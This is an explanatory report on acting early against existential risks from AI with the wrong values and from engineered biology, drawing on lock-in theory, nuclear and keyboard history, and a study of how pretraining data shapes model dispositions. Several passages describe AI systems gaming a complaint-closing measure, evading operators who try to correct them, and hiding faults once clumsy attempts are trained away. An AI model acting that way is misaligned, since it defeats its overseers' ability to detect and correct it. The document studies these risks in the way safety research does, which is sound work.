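# Shaping dangerous technologies before they are built: AI systems with the wrong values, and engineered biology

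## The argument and its terms

Many researchers who study threats to human survival think the gravest ones come from technologies still in development, chiefly advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered biology. Some also argue that people can influence such a technology more easily before its form has settled, so work on its dangers should start early, while much about it is still unknown. Beckstead and Ord (2014) made a version of this argument to the British government in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the chief scientific adviser's annual report.

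An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual natural example is an asteroid ten kilometres wide, like the one that struck the Earth 66 million years ago. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the term in *Existential risks* (2002) for dangers that are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not count, because humanity could eventually recover. A catastrophe that left survivors unable to rebuild society would count, as the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford policy group, noted in *Existential Risk* (2017).

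"Potential" is more open to dispute than "extinction". Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that defining the field by lost value ties it to one group's idea of what is valuable. They would study the risks separately from the question of what makes extinction, or one form of society, good or bad. Most of the argument about early action still holds if this objection is right, because it can be restated for extinction alone.

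An emerging technology is one still in development, whose final form and effects nobody yet knows. Nuclear fission was one in 1939, when Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about it in a letter, six years before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Engineered biology means the deliberate alteration or design of living things. It has produced useful medicines and some alarming results. Beckstead and Ord recount that in 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, a virus that mice normally survive, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even among mice immune to the original. Two years later another team raised the rate to 100%, though it also found therapies that could protect the mice.

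An AI system has the wrong values when it acts on goals or dispositions that its makers did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment. Suppose a firm trains a system to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the system starts closing complaints that nobody has dealt with. This fault is a nuisance, but someone can fix it. The existential worry is that a far more capable system with the same sort of fault could plan ahead and evade the people who try to correct it.

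### Four premises and a conclusion

In its policy form the argument comes from Beckstead and Ord's chapter, from the Global Priorities Project's report, and from a brief that seven researchers, Beckstead, Ord and Bostrom among them, wrote in 2014: the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014). The institute was a research centre at Oxford. None of the three documents has the argument as a list, but put in order it runs like this:

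1. The largest existential risks come from technologies still in development.
2. The form that those technologies will take is not yet determined.
3. What people do now can affect that form.
4. Nobody can rely on trial and error where one error may be final.
5. So action must come early, before the danger has shown itself.

The first premise, discussed in the next part of this section, gets the most support. The second and third get surprisingly little. The closest thing to a defence of them is a case study by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in Beckstead and Ord's chapter. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected commercial incentives to drive most of these technologies forward even if people worried about the risks, so the realistic task is to steer them. They also warned of lock-in, where an early choice is hard to reverse. Their example was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.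 If a country cooled the planet by pumping sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere and later stopped, the sudden warming might be catastrophic.

Cremer and Kemp criticize the field for an apparent technological determinism, the belief that technologies arrive more or less regardless of what people choose. If development is that hard to stop, a reader may fairly ask why it should be easy to steer. Both could be true, but someone has to show it for each technology.

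On the fourth premise, Beckstead and Ord concede that letting new machines fail and then fixing them has served societies well. Over 150 years, average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80, even with the harm from every accident included. But this record covers only failures that people survived and could fix. The premise also applies more strongly to some dangers than to others. The Global Priorities Project observed that some risks would either kill everyone or be averted altogether, while others could lead to a local or recoverable disaster instead. Where lesser disasters tend to come first, people can learn from them, so the case for acting before any harm appears is weaker.

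In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute argued that technologies may develop unexpectedly fast, so a political reaction on the brink of a breakthrough could come too late. But its researchers also thought many of the risks were too unknown, and some too distant, for policies aimed at a specific outcome. Most of their proposals were ways to prepare, such as reviews, forecasting, a culture of safety in laboratories, broad-spectrum vaccines and early-warning systems. For AI, they suggested subsidies for safe virtual environments in which to develop and test new systems. Shaping a technology is a more ambitious aim than preparing for it, and depends much more on the second and third premises.

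### The comparison with natural risks

Beckstead and Ord support the first premise by asking how dangerous nature has been. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. *Homo erectus*, which they treat as our closest ancestor, survived for about 1.8 million years, or 18,000 centuries. If nature carried a fixed chance *r* of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting *n* centuries would be (1 − *r*)^*n*. They try two values:

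- at a risk of 1 in 500 per century, (1 − 1/500)^2,000 ≈ 1.8%
- at a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 ≈ 2.7%

Beckstead and Ord describe both results as below 2%, which is a slip in the second case. To push survival for 18,000 centuries under 2%, the risk would have to be about 1 in 4,600. Nothing much hangs on the difference. In either case such long survival would have been a remarkable piece of luck if the natural risk were that high, so the risk is probably lower. (The 2% is the chance of the track record given the risk. It is not the chance that the risk is that high, a confusion that is easy to fall into.)

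In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) repeated the calculation more carefully and got results that roughly agree with the 2014 figures. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which makes the probability of surviving *t* years e^(−μ*t*). With a yearly risk above 1 in 87,000, humanity would have been less than a tenth as likely to survive 200,000 years as with a negligible risk. With a yearly risk above 1 in 14,000, it would have been less than a millionth as likely. If the record starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the one-tenth threshold falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century.

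Humanity's long record of survival might reflect luck instead of safety, because only a species that has survived can count its own years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this survivorship bias by adding a step at which early humans become capable of scientific observation. If extinction had been likely and the step slow, the rare lineages that completed it would have done so unusually fast and would have a short history, unlike ours. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias changes the bounds by at most a factor of two. The correction becomes severe only if the step needs a long and almost fixed time, which they consider implausible.

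So natural risk is small, and this conclusion is about as well supported as any in the subject. But the bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over human history, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it gives no guarantee about new ones. Low natural risk does not show that technological risk is high. To argue that it is, Beckstead and Ord cite nuclear weapons and President Kennedy's later remark that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". The 2019 paper uses the same remark in a calculation. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to human extinction, Kennedy's odds would put the risk for that year at more than four times the most conservative natural bound. Both inputs are uncertain, since the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption made for illustration and the odds are Kennedy's impression.

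Nuclear weapons also exist already, whereas the premise concerns technologies that do not, so linking the two requires a further judgement. In his literature review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly and thinks that technologies not yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of it. He may well be right. Still, the evidence is thinnest for the danger that the argument treats as largest, and a sceptic can accept all the claims about asteroids and volcanoes without changing their view of AI.

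### Why the danger might go unattended

Beckstead and Ord explain why governments and markets might not deal with the risk unprompted, even if the stakes are so high. Protection against extinction is a global public good, meaning that everybody benefits from it, including those who paid nothing. A country that pays for it bears the full cost but gets only its own share of the benefit, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Even a large country acting purely for its own citizens would do too little. Some threats are harder still to manage, because one country that refuses to comply could cause severe problems for all the rest.

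The protective measures are also bound to be speculative, which makes agreement hard. The Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that in an ordinary market, a few people who have thought about an unprecedented danger can back their judgement with money, and prices will come to reflect it even if nobody else has considered the danger. A global public good has no such price, so governments have to agree on how seriously to take the risk before they can share the cost of reducing it.

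Regulation is also politically difficult. Its costs fall on regulators and particular industries, which know exactly what they are paying and lobby against it. The benefits are spread thinly over everyone and are invisible when the precautions work. Most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote. The Global Priorities Project describes this problem as temporal free riding, in which living people benefit from inaction and leave the harm to their descendants. It also argues that people have poor intuitions about large numbers. In a 1992 study, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the answers were $80, $78 and $88.

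These incentives predict underinvestment, but they do not determine how much investment would be right. The Global Priorities Project itself supplied a good counter-example, the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, which came into force in 1989. Nearly every state has ratified it, even though no central body enforces it and the generation that paid for it will see only part of the benefit. This shows that states can overcome free riding, but governments acted after scientists had already discovered the damage. Early action would require much more of states, because they would have to cooperate against a harm that nobody has yet observed.

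### From a decisive advantage to wrong values

In the 2014 texts, the most prominent danger from AI was the power it could give whoever controlled it, rather than wrong values. Beckstead and Ord name one fear about AI in their opening pages, that rapid advances "could give a single country a decisive strategic advantage". The Future of Humanity Institute described how this might happen. A machine with general abilities could think fast, and its owners could copy and edit it, so progress from roughly human level to far beyond it might be swift. Whoever controlled such a machine would gain in strategy, hacking, research and economic output at once, perhaps by enough to dominate everyone else.

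Accidents came second, in a single short paragraph that recognisably describes the worry about wrong values. The institute's researchers wrote that a system above human level might take highly destructive actions if these were part of some unforeseen way to complete its task.

Beckstead and Ord touched on loss of control later in their chapter, mostly in reply to sceptics. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, brought together a panel of about 20 leading researchers to discuss the effects of their work. The group that considered the long term doubted that humans would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale and suggested telling the public so. Beckstead and Ord complained that the panel gave no reasons for its confidence and included no researcher who was worried. They noted that Stuart Russell, who co-wrote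 the standard AI textbook, had begun to speak publicly of AI as a possible existential risk.

The emphasis then shifted over about six years. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, discussed at length what goals a machine far more capable than any human would have and how its makers could control them. By 2017, the Global Priorities Project gave political instability one sentence and devoted more space to the difficulty of making such an opaque and powerful system behave well. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) treated the gap between human and machine goals as the field's central problem. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put "unaligned" AI at the top of his list of risks. The ÓhÉigeartaigh review identifies loss of control as the AI scenario most discussed and most directly linked to extinction, ahead of AI in warfare and AI that speeds up other dangerous sciences.

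The change matters because wrong values fit the second and third premises much better than a decisive advantage does. A system's values depend largely on how people train it, so when they are wrong, the fault is in the form of the technology itself. Who holds a powerful technology remains a question for diplomacy and law, however the machine works inside.

### What the experts have guessed

The 2014 texts drew on a survey that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when a machine might be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. Among the 100 most cited AI authors, 29 replied, and their median dates were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance.

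Those 29 gave a 60% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be good or extremely good, and an 8% chance that it would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The whole sample gave existential catastrophe 18%. Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence raised that average by giving 24%, while members of the Greek AI association gave 6%. These figures are means, which a few very pessimistic answers can raise. Beckstead and Ord wrongly attribute the 8% to the median respondent, and the policy brief reports it as 7%.

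Beckstead and Ord advised against taking the numbers at face value. Knowing how to build AI systems does not make researchers good at forecasting how those systems will affect society. Past predictions about AI have a mixed record, and 71 of the 100 leading authors did not respond. Another limitation is that the question did not ask what would cause the catastrophe, so it did not distinguish respondents who feared a war between AI-armed states from those who feared AI systems with the wrong values.

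Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are the best known in the field. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He offered these figures as orders of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to treat them as partly guesswork, and he cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who finds the pandemic figure too high. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had earlier called the likelihood of extinction from a biological agent "extremely low", though they did not rule it out.

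A 2008 survey of risk experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, close to Ord's total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord later worked, published the survey, and the respondents were participants in an Oxford conference on global risks. The same few names appear on most of the documents in this debate.

Larger polls have since reached well beyond that group. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the question's framing and the complaint that speculative scenarios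 distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts, which ran the poll, answers part of this in its *FAQ*. In 2023 it assigned three versions of the question at random, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. The wording therefore changes the result by about a factor of two, but respondents were still concerned under every version. AI researchers' skill at such forecasts remains as doubtful as it was in 2014.

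### Three meanings of "before"

The phrase "before they are built" is ambiguous, which causes much confusion. It can mean before the technology exists. The clearest case is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them, because such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, so stopping the research would sacrifice relatively little. However, researchers cannot test safeguards against an organism that does not yet exist.

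A technology may also be in use before its dangerous version exists. Bird flu similarly circulated long before the disputed experiments that produced strains able to pass between ferrets through the air. AI is now in this position. Beckstead and Ord wrote in 2014 that AI with general capabilities existed only in very primitive forms, which is no longer true. But people can still act before anyone builds a system capable enough to do permanent harm if it has the wrong values.

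The third meaning is "before the technology spreads." Somebody has already built it, and the open question is how many others will get it. Beckstead and Ord had this meaning in mind when they warned that engineered pathogens might become very hard to defend against once the knowledge and tools had spread worldwide. A recent AI example appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a study of expert predictions. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its model Mythos, and some forecasters took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon restrict model releases. Others replied that governments typically regulate how people deploy and use a technology, and seldom what a developer may publish.

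Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in another. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can keep a known pathogen from people who would misuse it, but that is little evidence that anyone can steer an invention that does not yet exist. The premises are also in tension, because a technology is easiest to change in the first sense of "before", when people know least about its harms, and its form has largely settled by the third, when they know most. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge.

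## How a technology's form becomes fixed

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that early on, people know too little to justify controlling a technology, but by the time its harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 review of his work by Genus and Stirling, found that researchers often cite this dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument, which includes a remedy.

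The first half of the dilemma is that many effects of a technology are hard to foresee, because they appear only once large numbers of people are using it. Engineers testing a motor car in 1890 could learn about its brakes, but they could not have learned about smog or suburbs from any test. More research can reduce this problem but not remove it, because the effects depend partly on choices that users have not yet made.

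Collingridge wrote of knowing enough about a technology to *warrant* controlling it, so a society that acts on weaker evidence faces a lower obstacle. The 1992 Rio Declaration accepted weaker evidence for environmental protection, stating that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But weak evidence will also count against some harmless inventions, and critics say that precaution can block almost anything new. People who worry about existential risk are in effect asking for a lower standard of proof because the stakes are so high.

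A technology is entrenched when investment, users and dependent systems have made it hard to change.

### Why change becomes expensive

The simplest reason a technology's form becomes fixed is that money has already been spent on it. Suppose a power station costs 30 a year to run, a better design would cost 20, and paying for construction adds 15 a year to either. Anyone starting from nothing would choose the new design, at 35 a year against 45. But an owner who has already paid for the old station compares 30 a year to keep running it with 35 to build and run a new one, so it makes sense to keep the worse design.

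Other systems also come to depend on the technology. Petrol cars needed refineries and filling stations, and suburbs later grew up around car travel. A rival engine then had to fit all of this or replace it. Training also makes a design harder to replace, since a mechanic or a reactor engineer has years of skill that may be of little use with another design.

A shared standard is hard for any one user to abandon alone. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it, so a company that changed alone would cut itself off from its neighbours, even if the new gauge were better.

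Finally, a successful technology creates organised interests. Collingridge thought experts were part of this problem because large organisations and governments commission their work, which tends to serve those clients' needs. He also worried about fields that a few experts dominate. Genus and Stirling recount how the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

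Forecasts can strengthen the effect. In what Collingridge called the hedging circle, energy planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they err on the high side when forecasting demand and build large power stations. Consumers use more electricity because it is plentiful, so demand grows as the planners predicted. This seems to justify the forecast and the building of more large stations.

*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post about nuclear power, notes that the historian Thomas Hughes called this kind of inertia "technological momentum". Such momentum can be overcome. In 1967 Sweden moved all its road traffic from the left side to the right in one night, because the government could make everyone change together. The Montreal Protocol removed chemicals that whole industries relied on. Old equipment also wears out eventually. Organised interests may be harder to dislodge,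 since a successful industry keeps earning money it can use to defend itself.

### How chance can pick the winner

The economist and engineer Brian Arthur offered an explanation of why one design becomes entrenched and its rival does not, and it does not depend on one being better. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) modeled adopters who choose one after another between two technologies. Economists resisted the idea, and IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, says it took six years and 14 rewrites before a journal published it in 1989. Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts over 13,000 citations of the published version.

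The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology pays each new adopter more as more people take it up. This can happen because makers learn from experience, or because users benefit from sharing a standard. Let nA and nB be the numbers who have already adopted technologies A and B. One type of adopter, whom Arthur labels R, gets a + r·nA from A and b + r·nB from B. These adopters naturally prefer A, so a is larger than b. They will nevertheless choose B if

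b + r·nB > a + r·nA, that is, if nB − nA > (a − b)/r.

With a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.5, the threshold is (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4. An R adopter switches to B once B leads by more than 4 adopters. Now add an equal number of adopters of a second type, S, with the opposite taste:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopters | 10 + 0.5·nA | 8 + 0.5·nB |
| S adopters | 8 + 0.5·nA | 10 + 0.5·nB |

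The two types arrive in random order. While neither technology leads by more than 4, everyone follows their own taste, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. (An adopter who is exactly indifferent also follows their own taste.) Once A is 5 ahead, S adopters choose it too, so its lead can only grow. The same happens for B if it gets 5 ahead. Arthur proved that with endless adopters one technology must eventually take the whole market, but nobody can tell beforehand which.

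Random walk theory gives A's chance of winning as L/(L + U), where U is the net gain in adopters that A needs to win and L is the net gain that B needs. At the start, both need 5, so A's chance is 50%, and lock-in takes 25 adoptions on average. If the first three arrivals are all R adopters, A needs only 2 more and B needs 8, so A's chance rises to 80%.

In this model, influence matters most early on. Persuading the first adopter to take A instead of B raises A's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. Once A is 50 adopters ahead, converting one person changes nothing, and even an adopter who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 23 to choose B, over twice B's original payoff of 10. Arthur warned that subsidies work badly in such a market, because a small one does nothing and a large one can drive out the leading technology.

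The technology that wins may also be the worse one. If S adopters get only 6 + 0.5·nA from A, B is better for the two groups taken together, and A must get 9 ahead to win S adopters over. A still has a 5/14 chance (about 36%) of taking the market. The worse technology can also win without chance. Suppose all adopters are alike, A is worth 10 + 0.5·nA to each, and B starts lower but improves faster, at 8 + nB. Everyone takes A, because it is worth more than B at the time they choose. The twenty-first adopter gets 20, but would have got 28 from B if the first twenty had all taken B.

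All of this depends on increasing returns. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine also coexisted into the 1920s, because one worked efficiently with a few grades of cotton and the other could handle many. Arthur adds that rivals may also share the market if the gains from adoption eventually level off. His model leaves out firms that own a technology and can cut its price to build an early lead, and people who guess what others will choose. He thought such guesses would usually make lock-in more likely, because even an expectation with little basis can be self-fulfilling.

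### Why most reactors use ordinary water

Nuclear power is the standard serious example of a technology's form becoming fixed. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs are cooled by gas or use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

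*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses Arthur's theory to explain why light water reactors became entrenched before rival designs were ready. The United States Navy had chosen light water for its submarines and developed it heavily, so it had a long head start when utilities began to buy reactors.

Utilities could hardly have corrected this, because they did not know what the plants would really cost. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) describes how two manufacturers sold 14 "turnkey" (ready-to-run) nuclear plants and lost heavily on them. Misled by the low prices, utilities ordered many more plants without turnkey contracts. As in the Collingridge dilemma, real figures for construction and operating costs arrived only after utilities had ordered most of the plants that exist today.

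The history supports Arthur's account of feedback better than his account of chance, because the naval programme was large and the people who ran it knew what they wanted. It shows that a determined early buyer can set the direction of an industry, which is partly encouraging for anyone hoping to shape a technology. But the Navy wanted a good engine for submarines, and civilian power inherited a design chosen for that purpose.

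It is harder to say whether the world got a worse reactor. Cowan reports that light water is generally thought inferior, and *Technology lock-in accidents* goes further and claims that it blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. But those alternatives never had comparable investment or experience, so nobody had the chance to find their faults, while light water's are known. The Chernobyl reactor used graphite instead of water to slow its neutrons, so a different design was not necessarily safer. Cowan makes a strong case for why light water won and stayed ahead, but a weaker one for how much the world lost as a result.

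### The keyboard dispute

The most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, is much less serious. Arthur described how Christopher Sholes's early typewriter jammed when its keys were in alphabetical order. In 1873 Sholes settled on an arrangement, now named after its first six letters, that made the typing bars come up from different directions in most words. Remington made about 1,000 of the machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, until almost every other manufacturer had copied it. August Dvorak patented a rival keyboard in the 1930s. Arthur had seen reports that it was 35% faster, but it never caught on.

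The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY story famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from the Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The Navy trials had poor controls, and Dvorak, who stood to gain from his patent, seems to have been involved in them. A 1956 study for the US government found that retraining typists on Dvorak had no advantage over giving QWERTY typists more practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had beaten real rivals, since many keyboards competed in the early years.

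Liebowitz and Margolis made the stronger case about typing speed. If the Dvorak keyboard is only slightly faster, or no faster, the world has lost little by ignoring it. Their criticism is weaker against the claim that a layout can outlast its original purpose, since QWERTY is on billions of devices that have no typebars to jam. Arthur thought this was the most common kind of lock-in. People adopt something for sound reasons, circumstances change, and by then too much depends on it to switch. His other examples included the programming language FORTRAN.

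Liebowitz and Margolis later objected more generally that lock-in counts as an avoidable error only if somebody could have recognised the better option at the time and brought it about at a reasonable cost. Otherwise it is bad luck that people notice only in hindsight. Evidence that technologies become entrenched is therefore not enough to justify early intervention. Whoever intervenes must also know which option is better, and according to the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, at that stage they probably do not.

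### Choice or competition

Historians and sociologists have long disagreed about how much choice societies have over the form a technology takes. Many hold that engineers, buyers and governments choose among possible designs and could often have chosen differently. Determinists reply that competition determines the outcome, because a country or firm that refuses a useful technology will lose ground to one that accepts it.

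Critics object to determinism on both political and historical grounds. Dotson (2015) considers the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable antidemocratic, because citizens who hold it see nothing to decide. *No True Scotland*, a newsletter post about divergent technologies in premodern societies, argues that there are more workable paths than people assume. Some alternatives certainly existed, such as a fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral whose hand turns anticlockwise. But a clock's direction gives nobody an advantage in trade or war, so the example is weak evidence about technologies that do give one.

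In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that both sides can be right within limits, depending mainly on the scale at which one looks. A historian who studies one laboratory over five years will find people making choices. Over centuries and across many countries, those choices may matter less, because military and economic competition favours the societies that adopted whatever made them strong.

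Competition should therefore influence a technology's form most where one design performs much better, rivals can see that it does, and falling behind is dangerous. A country facing an enemy with firearms, for example, has little choice about adopting them. People have more freedom to choose a design where several work about equally well, where nobody yet knows which is best, or where competitors can agree on limits and check that the others are keeping to them.

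In Arthur's model, competition can force everyone onto a single design even if it isn't the best and nobody chose it for society as a whole, a possibility that neither side emphasises. The history of light-water reactors combines all three accounts. The Navy chose the design under military pressure, and commercial competition then spread it to power stations with different needs.

This limits when the second and third premises of the argument for early action hold. People who want a safer form of a technology have the best chance if it performs nearly as well as the dangerous form, because an early push may then be enough. If it performs much worse, competitors have a continuing reason to abandon it, and its supporters must keep pushing for as long as the competition lasts.

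### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought people would always make mistakes about technology, so they should choose technologies that let them correct those mistakes. He did not expect better forecasts to solve his dilemma. He called the quality he wanted in a technology corrigibility, but AI researchers now use that word for an AI system's tendency to accept correction. This report instead uses "correctability" to mean how quickly and cheaply people can detect and reverse a mistaken decision.

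One of his measures was the control cost, the expense of applying a remedy after a decision turns out to be wrong. When nobody can estimate it, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since abandoning it wastes less money. He also valued decisions that tolerate error, meaning that people can discover and fix a mistake quickly and that the mistake makes little difference to the final result.

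Keeping several technologies available is another part of the remedy, because a society with alternatives can drop one that works badly. This costs money, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility often means giving up economies of scale. He preferred many small units to a few large ones. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs of an inflexible technology, and he found them in nuclear power, the American space shuttle, prefabricated tower blocks and large irrigation schemes in developing countries.

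These signs also help with the first half of the dilemma. Nobody in 1960 could have known exactly how a particular reactor programme would go wrong, but people could have seen that each reactor was large, slow to build and expensive to abandon, and learned from how earlier projects of that kind had turned out. Some of the knowledge people need is about a whole class of decisions, so they can get it from experience before the new technology exists.

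Genus and Stirling admire this approach but find gaps in it. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but he did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how they could prevail against powerful interests. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems that need fast, sweeping change, such as global warming. Genus and Stirling suggest that small steps can add up to radical change, but they concede that the tension remains.

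### When one error may be final

Existential risk creates a sharper conflict with Collingridge's method, which relies on mistakes that people can recover from. The fourth premise of the argument for early action is that some mistakes may leave no survivors to learn from them.

Collingridge's rule applies even here. According to Genus and Stirling, he held that societies ought to avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. Releasing a self-replicating organism that nobody can recall is such a decision. Its control cost is effectively unlimited, which is a reason to refuse it even if nobody can calculate the chance of disaster. Collingridge would have welcomed a reason that doesn't depend on that calculation, because he thought it deeply misleading to reduce ignorance to a single probability. He would presumably have distrusted estimates like Ord's 1 in 6.

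But refusal protects a country only if its rivals refuse too. This brings back the problem of competition, and correctability alone cannot solve it.

Collingridge's preference for small units can also backfire. Building many small power stations limits the loss from any one bad decision, because the damage from a failure is roughly proportional to the station's size. But if a pathogen spreads from person to person, an accident at a small laboratory could be as bad as one at a large institute. If many small laboratories can make such a pathogen, an accident could start a pandemic in more places. For dangers like this, a few closely watched sites may be safer, even though they are less flexible in Collingridge's sense.

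Lesser failures can help people prevent a fatal one if they come first, have the same cause and leave enough time to respond. An ordinary virus escaping from a laboratory reveals faults in containment that would matter just as much for a worse virus, but almost nothing about how mirror bacteria would spread in soil or in the human body. A weak AI system that clumsily evades its operators may give useful warning of what a stronger one could do. If its makers then train away only the clumsy attempts, the fault may remain but become harder to notice.

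Even a clear lesson addresses only the first half of the dilemma, because people learn about the danger but still face the cost of switching. The nuclear industry had severe accidents to learn from, yet *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that its dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer type of reactor. A small failure is much more useful if a workable alternative already exists. Somebody has to pay for that alternative before anyone knows whether it will be needed. The adopters in Arthur's model never would, because each chooses whatever is best at the time. Arthur suggested giving early explorers a limited right to compensation from later users, or having a central authority underwrite the exploration.

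## How AI systems come to have the wrong values

Replacing light-water reactors with another kind means designing, building and running the new reactor for years before anyone learns its faults. Developers may be able to correct a badly behaved AI system by training it differently, so values look like one of the easier features of AI to change, at least while developers still control the system and know what is wrong with it.

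A modern AI system's values come from training rather than from code that developers write line by line. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model's output does better on some measure. Developers choose the data and the measure, but they find out what goals or dispositions have resulted mostly by watching what the model does.

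### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the right token, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce these penalties. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 90% and about 4.6 when p is 1%.

A newly pretrained model has no single character, because to predict text well it has to be able to continue the speech of both a kind doctor and a murderer. But it takes on some characters more readily than others. People have written a great deal about AI systems that deceive or rebel, and a model may draw on that writing when it has to play an AI assistant.

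*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether this happens. The researchers compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them tempting but wrong.

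| Pretraining text | Wrong choices, scenarios like those in the invented documents | Wrong choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more convincing because the researchers had written no documents about those scenarios, so the models could not repeat an approved answer. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suspect that a model trained on no text about AI systems facing such a choice learns little about why one option is harmful.

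Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and frontier models need vastly more. But developers may be able to change this stage without repeating it. When Tice and colleagues added just one billion tokens at the end, half from documents about well-behaved AI, the model made the wrong choice 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when such documents were included throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

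Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example conversations so that it gives the same kind of answer. In preference training, they make the better of two answers to a request more likely. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. Developers can redo this stage far more cheaply than pretraining, but it builds on whatever dispositions the model already has. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose wrongly in 34% of scenarios, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI.

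It is unclear how long such effects last. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites work by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of a similar method often disappeared during later post-training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Tice and colleagues also found that, after post-training, the model trained with documents about badly behaved AI made fewer wrong choices than the model trained with ordinary text. Nobody has properly explained this result. Developers can evidently change a model's dispositions at this stage, but they cannot yet predict the final dispositions very well.

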